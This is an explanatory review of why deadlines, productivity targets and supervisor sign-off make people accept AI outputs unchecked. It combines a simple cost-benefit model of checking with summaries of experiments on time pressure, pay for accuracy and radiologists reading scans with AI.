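# Context-induced automation: how deadlines, targets and sign-off make unchecked reliance on AI rational

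## Why accepting an AI's answer unchecked can be rational

In context-induced automation, the conditions of a job lead a person to accept an AI system's output routinely instead of using their own judgement, without any formal decision to automate the work. The person keeps the post and the responsibility but stops making the effort to check whether an output is right before acting on it. The term is not an established one. Much of the relevant research grew out of studies of cockpits and industrial control rooms, and uses older names.

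In an accounts office, for example, an AI system reads each supplier invoice and proposes an amount, a supplier and a budget code. A clerk accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, which makes the clerk a reviewer (the person who must decide what happens to an AI system's output, whatever their job title). In the first weeks, the clerk compares the scan of every invoice with the purchase order, and the proposals are nearly always right. Then the office manager sets a productivity target (a required amount of output, speed or tool use on which managers judge a worker) of a certain number of invoices per hour, and a supervisor starts to approve each day's invoices in one batch. By the end of the quarter, the clerk opens a scan only when an amount looks odd. Nobody told the clerk to stop checking, and the manager still believes that a person reviews every invoice.

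Older terms cover parts of what happens in that office. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as when the clerk passes an invoice on which the system has misread 1,400 as 14,000. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, distinguishes both from trust. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. Someone with little trust in a system may still have to rely on it, and our clerk may well think poorly of the software but pass its proposals anyway.

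Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It produces errors of commission, such as when a clerk replaces a correct budget code with the wrong one that the system proposes, and errors of omission, such as when the clerk pays a duplicate invoice because no warning appeared. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right. Both terms tend to imply a failure of attention or judgement. That may be the cause, but the clerk's behaviour could also be a sensible response to the conditions of the job.

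### Control rooms before AI

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants where engineers had automated normal running and left a human operator to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also fail to monitor automatic controls that have worked acceptably for a long time. The classic way to make them pay attention was to have them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

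Bainbridge's more serious point concerned competence. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she wrote. The operator also loses practice, so someone with years of experience at the controls may become inexperienced again after a long spell of watching, a loss usually called deskilling. Bainbridge also reported an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. Early work therefore recognised that checking takes effort, but did not yet treat that effort as something people weigh when deciding whether to check.

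Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either. This is the standard psychological account, and a strong one. Its central condition, several tasks competing for one person's attention, is also an economic trade-off, because time spent checking the machine's output is not available for other tasks.

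### The reviewer's choice

Suppose an AI system's output is right with probability r. Checking one output takes the reviewer time and effort valued at c, and if the output is wrong, the check catches the error with probability d. If a wrong output gets through, the reviewer's expected loss is L, which covers the time spent putting things right, the reprimand and the lost bonus, discounted for the chance that nobody ever finds the error or traces it back to the reviewer.

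A reviewer who accepts without checking expects to lose (1 − r) × L. A reviewer who checks pays c every time and still loses L when the check misses an error, for an expected total of c + (1 − r) × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting one from the other, checking pays when

(1 − r) × d × L > c

The left side is the loss a check prevents on average. The organisation can do the same calculation with its own L, which is usually larger because it bears the overpayment, the lawsuit or the lost customer.

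Some invented figures, in minutes of ordinary working time, show how far apart the two answers can be. A check takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of errors. A missed error does harm equal to 500 minutes for the clerk, about one working day, and 5,000 minutes for the organisation.

| AI accuracy | Loss a check prevents, reviewer | Loss a check prevents, organisation | Cost of the check | Who gains from checking |
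|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 200 | 10 | both |
| 95%, with a target | 20 | 200 | 30 for the reviewer | the organisation only |
| 99% | 4 | 40 | 10 | the organisation only |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 4 | 10 | neither |

In the row with a target, the hourly quota makes each minute three times as valuable to the clerk, so a 10-minute check takes up time worth 30 ordinary minutes. The clerk stops checking, although the AI and the invoices have not changed. With these figures, the organisation would still benefit from the check even if the quota reflects a real backlog that makes its own minutes more valuable too, because it would save 200 minutes in exchange for 30.

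Without a target, the clerk gains from checking only while the AI is less than 97.5% accurate, so at 99% the clerk stops checking. The organisation gains from checks until the AI is 99.75% accurate. Between 97.5% and 99.75%, the organisation would therefore benefit from checks that the clerk has no reason to make. The target widens this range by lowering its start to 92.5%.

Other working conditions affect the same four quantities. A slow document archive raises c. Hierarchical validation, meaning a superior's approval of the AI tool or of work produced with it, can lower L, because a supervisor who signs a batch shares the blame with the clerk. If the signature halves the clerk's loss to 250 minutes, a check at 95% accuracy takes 10 minutes and prevents a loss of exactly 10 minutes on average. In some workplaces, a reviewer who overrides the AI's recommendation must also justify the decision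 in writing, which reduces the benefit of checking.

An employer can raise L, the clerk's loss from a missed error, through penalties or bonuses, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. To keep the clerk checking, L must exceed 250 minutes at 95% accuracy, 1,250 at 99%, and 12,500, or more than five working weeks, at 99.9%. Yin, Su and Li proved a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). If pay depends linearly on the accuracy of the finished work, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Any other pay rule that rewards accuracy alone also requires payments that grow without limit as p approaches zero, though the proven minimum rate of growth is slower. The result extends work by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI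 contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their work by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, says that a rational manager may therefore prefer a less reliable AI system to keep people engaged.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI fail on purpose in a known share of tasks and pay a bonus for catching those failures. The incentive to check then depends on the planting rate instead of the AI's natural error rate. If the accounts office corrupted 5% of its invoices, and each planted error the clerk missed also lost the clerk 500 minutes, a clerk with a 99% accurate AI would face errors in about 6% of invoices, and a 10-minute check would again save around 24 minutes. Bainbridge had advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because she thought operators would stop trusting the system. She was writing about live control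 of an industrial plant, where deliberate errors are more dangerous than in paperwork. Planted errors work only as long as reviewers cannot tell them from the AI's natural errors.

### What the inequality leaves out

This calculation treats d, the share of errors that a check catches, as fixed, but d probably falls as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so very accurate output can take more effort to verify. This weakens the organisation's case for checking as well as the clerk's. At 99% accuracy, if the check catches only one error in five, the organisation saves 10 minutes for every 10 it spends checking, so it gains nothing.

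It also assumes that a check never does harm. Suppose the clerk wrongly changes one correct proposal in a hundred. At 99% accuracy, the organisation would lose about 50 minutes per invoice on average to those changes, more than the 40 that the check saves. For the check to do more good than harm, the clerk would have to wrongly change fewer than about 8 correct proposals in a thousand, which is below the machine's own error rate of 10 in a thousand. At 99.9% accuracy, the limit falls to about 8 in ten thousand.

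Reviewers can also check part of an answer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a test of checking effort in which one AI model reviewed another's drafts, a single lookup caught 32% of the faulty drafts, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. When the first lookup catches this many, a quick glance can remain worthwhile long after a full check no longer is. Suppose the accounts clerk can catch a quarter of errors with a one-minute glance. At 99% accuracy, the glance prevents an average loss of 1.25 minutes, so it is worth making until the target triples the value of the minute it takes. The clerk in the example did something similar, opening a scan only when an amount looked odd.

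Finding an error also creates work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) extends the simple formula to a worker who must redo the task by hand after detecting an error, and may get it wrong. It replaces L with L × p − C, where p is the worker's accuracy and C the effort of doing the task by hand. If the clerk needs an hour to redo a bad invoice and gets it right nine times in ten, the 500 minutes saved by catching an error fall to 390. When the AI is 97% accurate, a check then prevents a loss of about 9 minutes, compared with 12 under the simple formula, and the clerk no longer has a reason to check.

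### Accepting or doing the work afresh

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a different choice. Their decision-maker either accepts the AI's answer or sets it aside and solves the task alone. A correct result earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving takes effort λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, a comparison of the expected payoffs leads the person to accept when

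P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term causes the over-reliance. Suppose that solving a problem takes 40 minutes and that a right result is worth 500 minutes more than a wrong one. The term is then 40/500, or 0.08, and someone who would be right 97% of the time does best to accept an AI that is right only 89% of the time. Holstein and colleagues stress that this over-reliance arises "even under perfect information" and disappears entirely only when solving the problem takes no effort. They name medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as particular concerns, because large caseloads and time pressure keep the burden of effort high. They also tested a bonus for independent work.

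The two models have the same form. A reviewer who checks an AI's answer ends up right with probability r + (1 − r) × d. Substituting that for P_H, c for λ and L for γ + β turns the condition for accepting into (1 − r) × d × L ≤ c, which is the earlier inequality reversed. The models differ in the alternative to accepting. Someone who solves the task afresh discards the AI's answer, which is a mistake if the AI is more accurate. Someone who checks keeps the answer unless they find an error, so checking can be worthwhile even for a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI, provided that errors leave traces the reviewer can find. If they leave none, d is near zero and the reviewer is in the same position as Bainbridge's monitor.

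Huang and colleagues show that a worker with no bias or false beliefs can rationally accept an AI's answers unchecked, even when the AI succeeds less often than the worker. In their numerical illustration, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success adds 8 to the worker's payoff and failure subtracts 6; for the institution, the figures are 14 and 12. Doing the task by hand takes effort, which subtracts 2 from the worker's payoff and 30% of that amount from the institution's. A worker who cannot detect AI errors averages 2.5 by hand and 3.1 by delegating without checking. The worker therefore delegates, and the institution's average payoff falls from 6.9 to 4.9.

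### Whose mistake it is

In the invented office, when the AI is 99.9% accurate, accepting its answers unchecked is the right policy for both the clerk and the organisation. One invoice in a thousand will still go through wrong, and each counts as over-reliance if the term is defined case by case, but checking would cost more than it saved. At 99% accuracy, or at 95% when the clerk has a target to meet, unchecked acceptance is rational for the clerk but a loss for the organisation. Telling the clerk to be more careful does not fix this, because the cause is what the organisation rewards.

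The remaining possibility is that the clerk is wrong about how accurate the AI is. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time but the clerk believes it is right 99% of the time. The clerk expects a check to prevent a loss of 4 minutes when it would prevent a loss of 40, and so skips a check that would have been worth making for the clerk's own sake. In this case, information about the AI's true accuracy would help.

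Skipping the check can be right for both clerk and organisation without being right for everyone. The organisation's 5,000 minutes may leave out losses to people who have no say, such as a supplier who goes unpaid. If the supplier's loss from a missed error is equivalent to 50,000 minutes, the check is worth 40 minutes even at 99.9% accuracy, but the clerk and the organisation both still have reason to skip it.

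### Inattention and misjudgement

Few reviewers calculate whether checking is worth the time, but a clerk who feels the pressure of the quota every hour and never hears about a missed error can still drift into accepting the AI's answers unchecked. Reviewers may instead approve errors because they misjudge how accurate the AI is, or because they mean to check but fail to pay attention, as one would expect from Parasuraman and Manzey's account. These cases look alike from the outside because in each one a person approves a wrong output.

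The most useful evidence comes from varying the time or effort a check takes, or the reviewer's own loss from an error, while the AI and the task stay the same. If the amount of checking changes in response, a fixed blind spot cannot fully explain unchecked reliance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length treatment of AI coding tools, summarises a study in which participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more salient. The effort finding supports a rational-choice explanation, but the salience finding is more ambiguous because making consequences vivid may work by catching attention. According to the same book, researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions carry over to AI systems that act on their own.

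Telling reviewers the AI's true error rate helps show why they skip checks. Their checking should change if they had misjudged the AI, but not if they already knew the rate and thought checking wasn't worth the trouble. *Counting the Bandages* gives limited evidence that a reviewer with accurate information can behave roughly as the arithmetic predicts. Its AI reviewer, when told the true error rate, checked more as that rate rose. At a 5% error rate, where a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30, 54% of reviews covered every line. The reviewer did not follow the model exactly, and used partial checks less than it should have. These results are not evidence about people, who get tired and bored.

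Inattention is easiest to identify when a check takes almost no effort and a missed error would have serious consequences for the reviewer. A reviewer who looks straight at a wrong figure under those conditions and passes it has not made a sensible trade-off. Bainbridge's operators, who wrote down numbers without noticing them, fit that description. Which outputs go unchecked also helps distinguish inattention from a choice to save effort. Someone saving effort should skip the items least likely to be wrong or least likely to do harm if they are, whereas an inattentive reviewer's misses should depend less on the stakes.

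Over time the explanations overlap. A clerk who stops checking for good reasons also stops learning how often the AI is wrong. If a software update lowers its accuracy from 99% to 90%, checking becomes worthwhile again, but the clerk has no way of noticing, so a policy that was rational becomes a mistake. Lack of practice also favours not checking, because it makes the clerk's checks less effective. If they come to catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, a 10-minute check prevents an average loss of only 10 minutes, even at 95% accuracy and with no target to meet.

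## Experiments with deadlines and with pay for accuracy

If accepting AI advice unchecked is a choice, people should follow wrong advice more often when time is short and less often when they are paid for right answers. Researchers have tested both predictions. Paying for accuracy reduces how often people follow wrong advice but far from eliminates it. Deadlines have a smaller and less certain effect, partly because of how the experiments imposed them.

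### How often people follow a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer about half of the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, always with a short explanation.

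In the first experiment, 238 people in a university laboratory could consult the chatbot and 121 worked without it. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Journalists tend to report that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, as The Next Web did in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. That figure covers only the problems on which participants consulted the chatbot. Of all the problems for which the chatbot would have given a wrong answer, participants asked for that answer and adopted it on about 42%.

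Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", but they write that it is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their figures support this. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. The chatbot was right half of the time, so an average participant who copied all its answers would have done slightly better than by working alone, with far less effort. Participants who had the chatbot solved 71.0% of the problems when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, or about 51% overall.

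| Shaw and Nave's experiments | Followed a wrong answer after asking | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with the chatbot available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 79.8% | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 74.6% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds per problem | 72.3% | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 80.0% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 57.7% | 64.2% | 63.3% |

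In the first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers. A rational account predicts this because they had more to lose by deferring, but they may simply have found the errors easier to spot.

The participants' confidence fits less well with a deliberate trade-off. Someone who knowingly skips a check to save effort should be less sure of the result, yet people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. In the third experiment, which asked for a rating after every answer, confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Many participants probably thought it was more accurate than it was, and they received no information in the first two experiments that would have corrected this.

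### Deadlines

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 228 participants had 30 seconds for each problem and 257 had as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed problem. On that problem, the time limit cut the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%, which gave people a better reason to rely on a chatbot that was right half of the time. They did not rely on it more, consulting it on 49.9% of problems under the limit and 53.9% without one, and they followed its wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

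The time limit mainly reduced people's ability to correct the AI, which is d in the earlier inequality. Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments and looked at the cases in which a participant had asked the chatbot and received a wrong answer. Under the time limit, participants rejected that answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of these cases, a drop of about 12 percentage points. The share of cases in which they rejected it but still got the problem wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. The share in which they followed the chatbot rose by roughly 4 points, by a count that differs slightly from the one in the table.

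Asking the chatbot also used up part of the 30 seconds, so the limit made it harder to defer to the chatbot as well as to think. Participants under the limit followed even correct answers less often (67.4% against 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time. By contrast, an accounts clerk already has the AI's proposal on the screen, and accepting it is the quickest option.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, came closer to that situation. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, a routine judgement that helps decide whether a sample is suitable for a genetic test. Each participant assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's estimate shown. The study used a real AI, which was accurate on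 about half of the images and often far off on the others. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

Across both rounds, the countdown had no statistically significant effect on the average error. When participants used the AI, they missed the true figure by an average of 11.74 percentage points without the countdown and 12.23 with it. When they worked alone, they missed by 13.55 and 15.29 points. This last difference was just statistically significant when Rosbach and colleagues tested that round separately.

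Rosbach and colleagues also counted the cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct estimate, meaning one on the right side of the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing. There were 19 such cases among 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 among 280 without it, or about 7% each. The rate would be higher if it covered only correct estimates followed by wrong advice, because the advice was right for many of the 280. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it may have made the resulting errors larger. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.79 points with the countdown and 19.42 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely within both, this difference could easily be chance, and the researchers report it only as a description.

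Their measure of reliance gives firmer evidence. It shows how far each participant moved from their own earlier estimate toward the AI's, from 0 (ignored the AI) to 1 (adopted its figure). The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a small but statistically significant difference. A pathologist who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI figure of 60% would end up at about 50% without the countdown and 51% with it.

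*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, examines confirmation bias, here the readiness to accept wrong AI advice that agrees with one's own mistake. The analysis covers cases in which the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction. Without the countdown, every 10 extra points between the AI's figure and the expert's earlier estimate left the final estimate another 6.5 points away from the AI's. With the countdown, the distance grew by only 5.6 points. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as weaker confirmation bias under time pressure. But experts who gave more weight to all advice, whether or not it agreed with their own view, would produce the same drop, and the paper itself suggests that automation bias may take over when time is short. On that reading, the two papers don't conflict, and both describe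 one modest shift towards the AI.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured checking more directly in a baggage-screening experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images. Participants had to uncover each image piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could see how much of a bag each participant had searched before deciding. The group given ten seconds per image answered 90.4% correctly, while the group given five seconds answered 83.7% correctly, mostly because they missed more weapons. For half of the images, an automated aid indicated whether the bag contained a threat, and it was right 85% of the time.

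Participants searched less of a harmless bag before clearing it when they had the aid and when they had only five seconds, but the deadline did not make them depend more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues note that the earlier experiments to find greater dependence under deadlines used much tighter limits and highly reliable aids. Their own participants were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it, so relying on it less was sensible. Even at five seconds per image, someone who always followed the aid would have scored 85%, hardly better than the 83.7% that people in that group scored.

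Deadlines can also make reliance on an AI the better choice. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents, some less trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision about a civic problem. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a language model from the start, some only in the final third of the time, and some not at all. With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone. With 30 minutes, people who began alone wrote better essays.

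The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began alone, but did little for those who had the model from the start. In the 30-minute condition, the early users also remembered less of the documents' contents. So an employer who relaxes a deadline after people have become used to starting with the AI may not get much more thinking from them. However, Zhi and colleagues scored essay quality and did not plant errors to see who would accept them.

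Across these experiments, short time limits often made people less accurate, but they increased deference by a few percentage points at most, and not measurably in the baggage experiment. This is weak support for the idea that deadlines cause over-reliance. However, Shaw and Nave, Rosbach and colleagues, and Rieger and colleagues all set a separate time limit for each item, which differs from a productivity target. A pathologist who accepted the AI's figure after three seconds could not spend the other seven on the next image. Under a target, time saved on one item can be spent on another, which is why the quota tripled the value of the invented clerk's minutes. Rosbach and colleagues make a similar point about their own profession, where deadlines take the form of a number of specimens to get through rather than a time limit for each. Their experiment tests whether hurry impairs an expert's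 judgement. It provides little evidence on whether an expert with many specimens waiting would skip checks to finish sooner.

### Pay for accuracy

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI and its answer was wrong, they followed it 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They followed correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious of the AI.

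Even with pay and feedback, participants solved only 45.5% of problems when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% without it. The experiment also does not separate the effect of pay from that of feedback. Pay raises the loss from an error, while feedback lets people discover that the chatbot is often wrong. If participants had simply overestimated the chatbot, feedback alone might have produced much of the improvement.

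Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied pay without adding feedback. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and used Step 3.5 Flash, a language model chosen because it almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost money by declining.

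Without pay, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly when they had no AI and 9.2% when they had it. Pay raised accuracy with the AI from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in another and from 7% to 14% in the last, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. The Next Web summarized these results as 9% with the AI, 16% with the AI and pay, and 27% without the AI, and said that money "barely helped". By those figures, though, pay of at most 60 cents closed almost two fifths of the gap between people with the AI and people without it.

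The improvement probably came from people relying on the AI less. Money cannot make someone remember a film, and in two of the three experiments pay did not improve the accuracy of participants without the AI. Pay led participants with the AI to consult it less often over the six questions, 4.93 times instead of 5.44 in one experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in another. Access to AI did not weaken the effect of pay on people's willingness to say "I don't know", although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that it would. When they reminded participants of the stakes before every question, pay raised the share of questions that people declined to answer from 32% to 41% without the AI and from 2% to 8% with it.

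The small number of refusals is still striking, because declining takes no effort. In the experiment with reminders, paid participants who had the AI answered 16% of questions correctly, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. They gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so on average they lost about 36 cents over the six questions. Paid participants without the AI lost about 3 cents, and someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Saving effort can explain why people accepted the AI's answer without looking for a better one, but not why they bet money on it instead of declining.

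The likely explanation is that participants believed the AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it. Their belief had some basis, since Marcoccia and colleagues report that newer models frequently answered most of the same questions correctly. Pay gives people a reason to doubt an answer, but they don't learn from it how often the AI is wrong. That may be why pay had a larger effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment, which combined it with feedback, although the tasks also differed in how easily a person could work out the right answer.

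The paid group, who lost a few cents for each error, followed the same wrong advice less often than the unpaid group. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI access changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity for it.

### A bonus for deciding alone

An employer could also pay people for not relying on the AI. Holstein and colleagues, whose model appeared in the previous section, tried this with 180 online participants who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. They had five minutes for 30 images, so time spent on one image left less for the others, as under a productivity target. Because everyone had the same limit, the experiment does not show how the limit affected their choices.

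The experiment compared three pay schemes with the same maximum of £1.80. The first paid 6 pence for every correct answer, however the participant reached it. The flat bonus scheme paid 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 pence if the participant chose to work alone. The targeted scheme also paid 3 pence for a correct answer, but its bonus for working alone was 6 pence and applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low.

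| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Measured reliance on the AI fell sharply under the flat bonus, but accuracy also fell slightly. Many participants got around the scheme by choosing to classify the image themselves and then entering the answer the AI had just given them. Self-classified answers that matched the AI's made up 45.4% under the flat bonus and 17.3% without a bonus. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they copied the AI for the money. A company that counted how often its reviewers overrode or bypassed the AI would have wrongly judged the flat bonus a great success.

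The targeted bonus worked better because it paid for effort where effort was useful. On images that people usually classify better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, and people worked more slowly, which Holstein and colleagues attribute partly to a heavier mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the flat bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. A manager with a volume target would therefore prefer the flat bonus, even though people gamed it.

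### From a short task to a job

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than most employers would tolerate. As the previous section showed, the reward needed to keep people checking rises as errors become rarer. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's third experiment was wrong about half of the time. If an AI were wrong 1% of the time, an employer would have to offer $10 per item to match their 20 cents, even without counting the lottery. The fall in deference they found is therefore a poor guide to what a bonus would do in an office with accurate software. Marcoccia and colleagues likewise note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

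Losses at work can be much larger than 10 or 20 cents. A reviewer may face a reprimand or dismissal, and a patient may suffer harm. But the participants who stood to lose money lost it for every wrong answer, whereas a clerk's error may be discovered months later or never. It is hard to say in general whether a small, certain loss influences people more than a large, improbable one.

Participants also worked alone. No superior had approved the chatbot or would sign off the answers, and nobody had to explain to a colleague why they had rejected its advice. Experiments on accountability require people to justify their decisions, but the experiments here cannot show how a superior's approval or sign-off affects checking. They do show that people defer to wrong answers without encouragement from a superior. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which had no deadline, participants followed the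 chatbot's wrong answers four times out of five after consulting it.

Most of the tasks required no professional skill, and most participants had little reason to care about the result once they had been paid. The pathologists were the exception, and they were fairly reluctant to change their estimates. In only 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI's help, the AI contradicted the expert's earlier estimate and the expert then moved to the other side of the 25% threshold. But the pathologists judged images without any information about the patient, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the pathologists may have taken less care than in their everyday work.

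Finally, these experiments were brief. Shaw and Nave's participants had access to the chatbot on at most seven problems, and the pathologists saw the AI's estimates for 20 images. After approving several thousand outputs, a reviewer may have learned how often the system fails, or may have stopped looking for failures and lost practice at the task, but neither change can develop in a single session.

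## Doctors who read scans with AI every day

A radiologist who works with AI may see thousands of its answers a year, most of them right. Long before hospitals had AI, researchers began using simulated aircraft to study how such experience affects a person's ability to catch the wrong ones.

### Why steady reliability hides failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people on a flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system detected and corrected malfunctions. They had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching far fewer of its failures than people with the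 variable one.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the same design with 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. At high reliability the system corrected 14 and left two to the participant, while at low reliability it corrected nine and left seven. After the fourth ten-minute block, the variable group was catching more than 80% of the failures, but the constant group's rate stayed low. The researchers switched the system off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but did not catch up, although both groups had monitored the gauges equally well by hand before the experiment began.

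The researchers' explanation is that people form a view of a device when they first use it and keep revising that view only if the device's reliability keeps changing. The set-up also gave people little reason to revise their view. A malfunction nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds, and the green "OK" light stayed on throughout, so someone who had stopped watching the gauges could easily miss it.

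These results only partly fit the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the errors it would catch. Participants in the 1993 experiments detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whatever the system's reliability, so competing tasks did affect how well they monitored. But when reliability was constant, people whose system missed seven of 16 malfunctions did not monitor it significantly better than people whose system missed only two. If they were weighing effort against errors, they should have watched the worse system more closely. With 24 participants across all conditions, a moderate difference could have gone undetected, but probably not a large one.

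A doctor who has grown used to a reliable AI may miss its errors because they inspect less of the image, look straight at the evidence without taking it in, or have become worse at reading scans themselves (deskilling). A hospital could correct the first two by changing how doctors use the AI, but a doctor who has lost the skill needs to relearn it.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

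| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last column weights the two rates by how often the AI was right. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, well above the less experienced groups and about level with the best. The radiologists could not know this, but deferring to the AI was a better policy than it looks from the low figures in the middle of the table.

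Those low figures also don't show how much harm the AI did, because the researchers did not compare them with the radiologists' performance without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging noted. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

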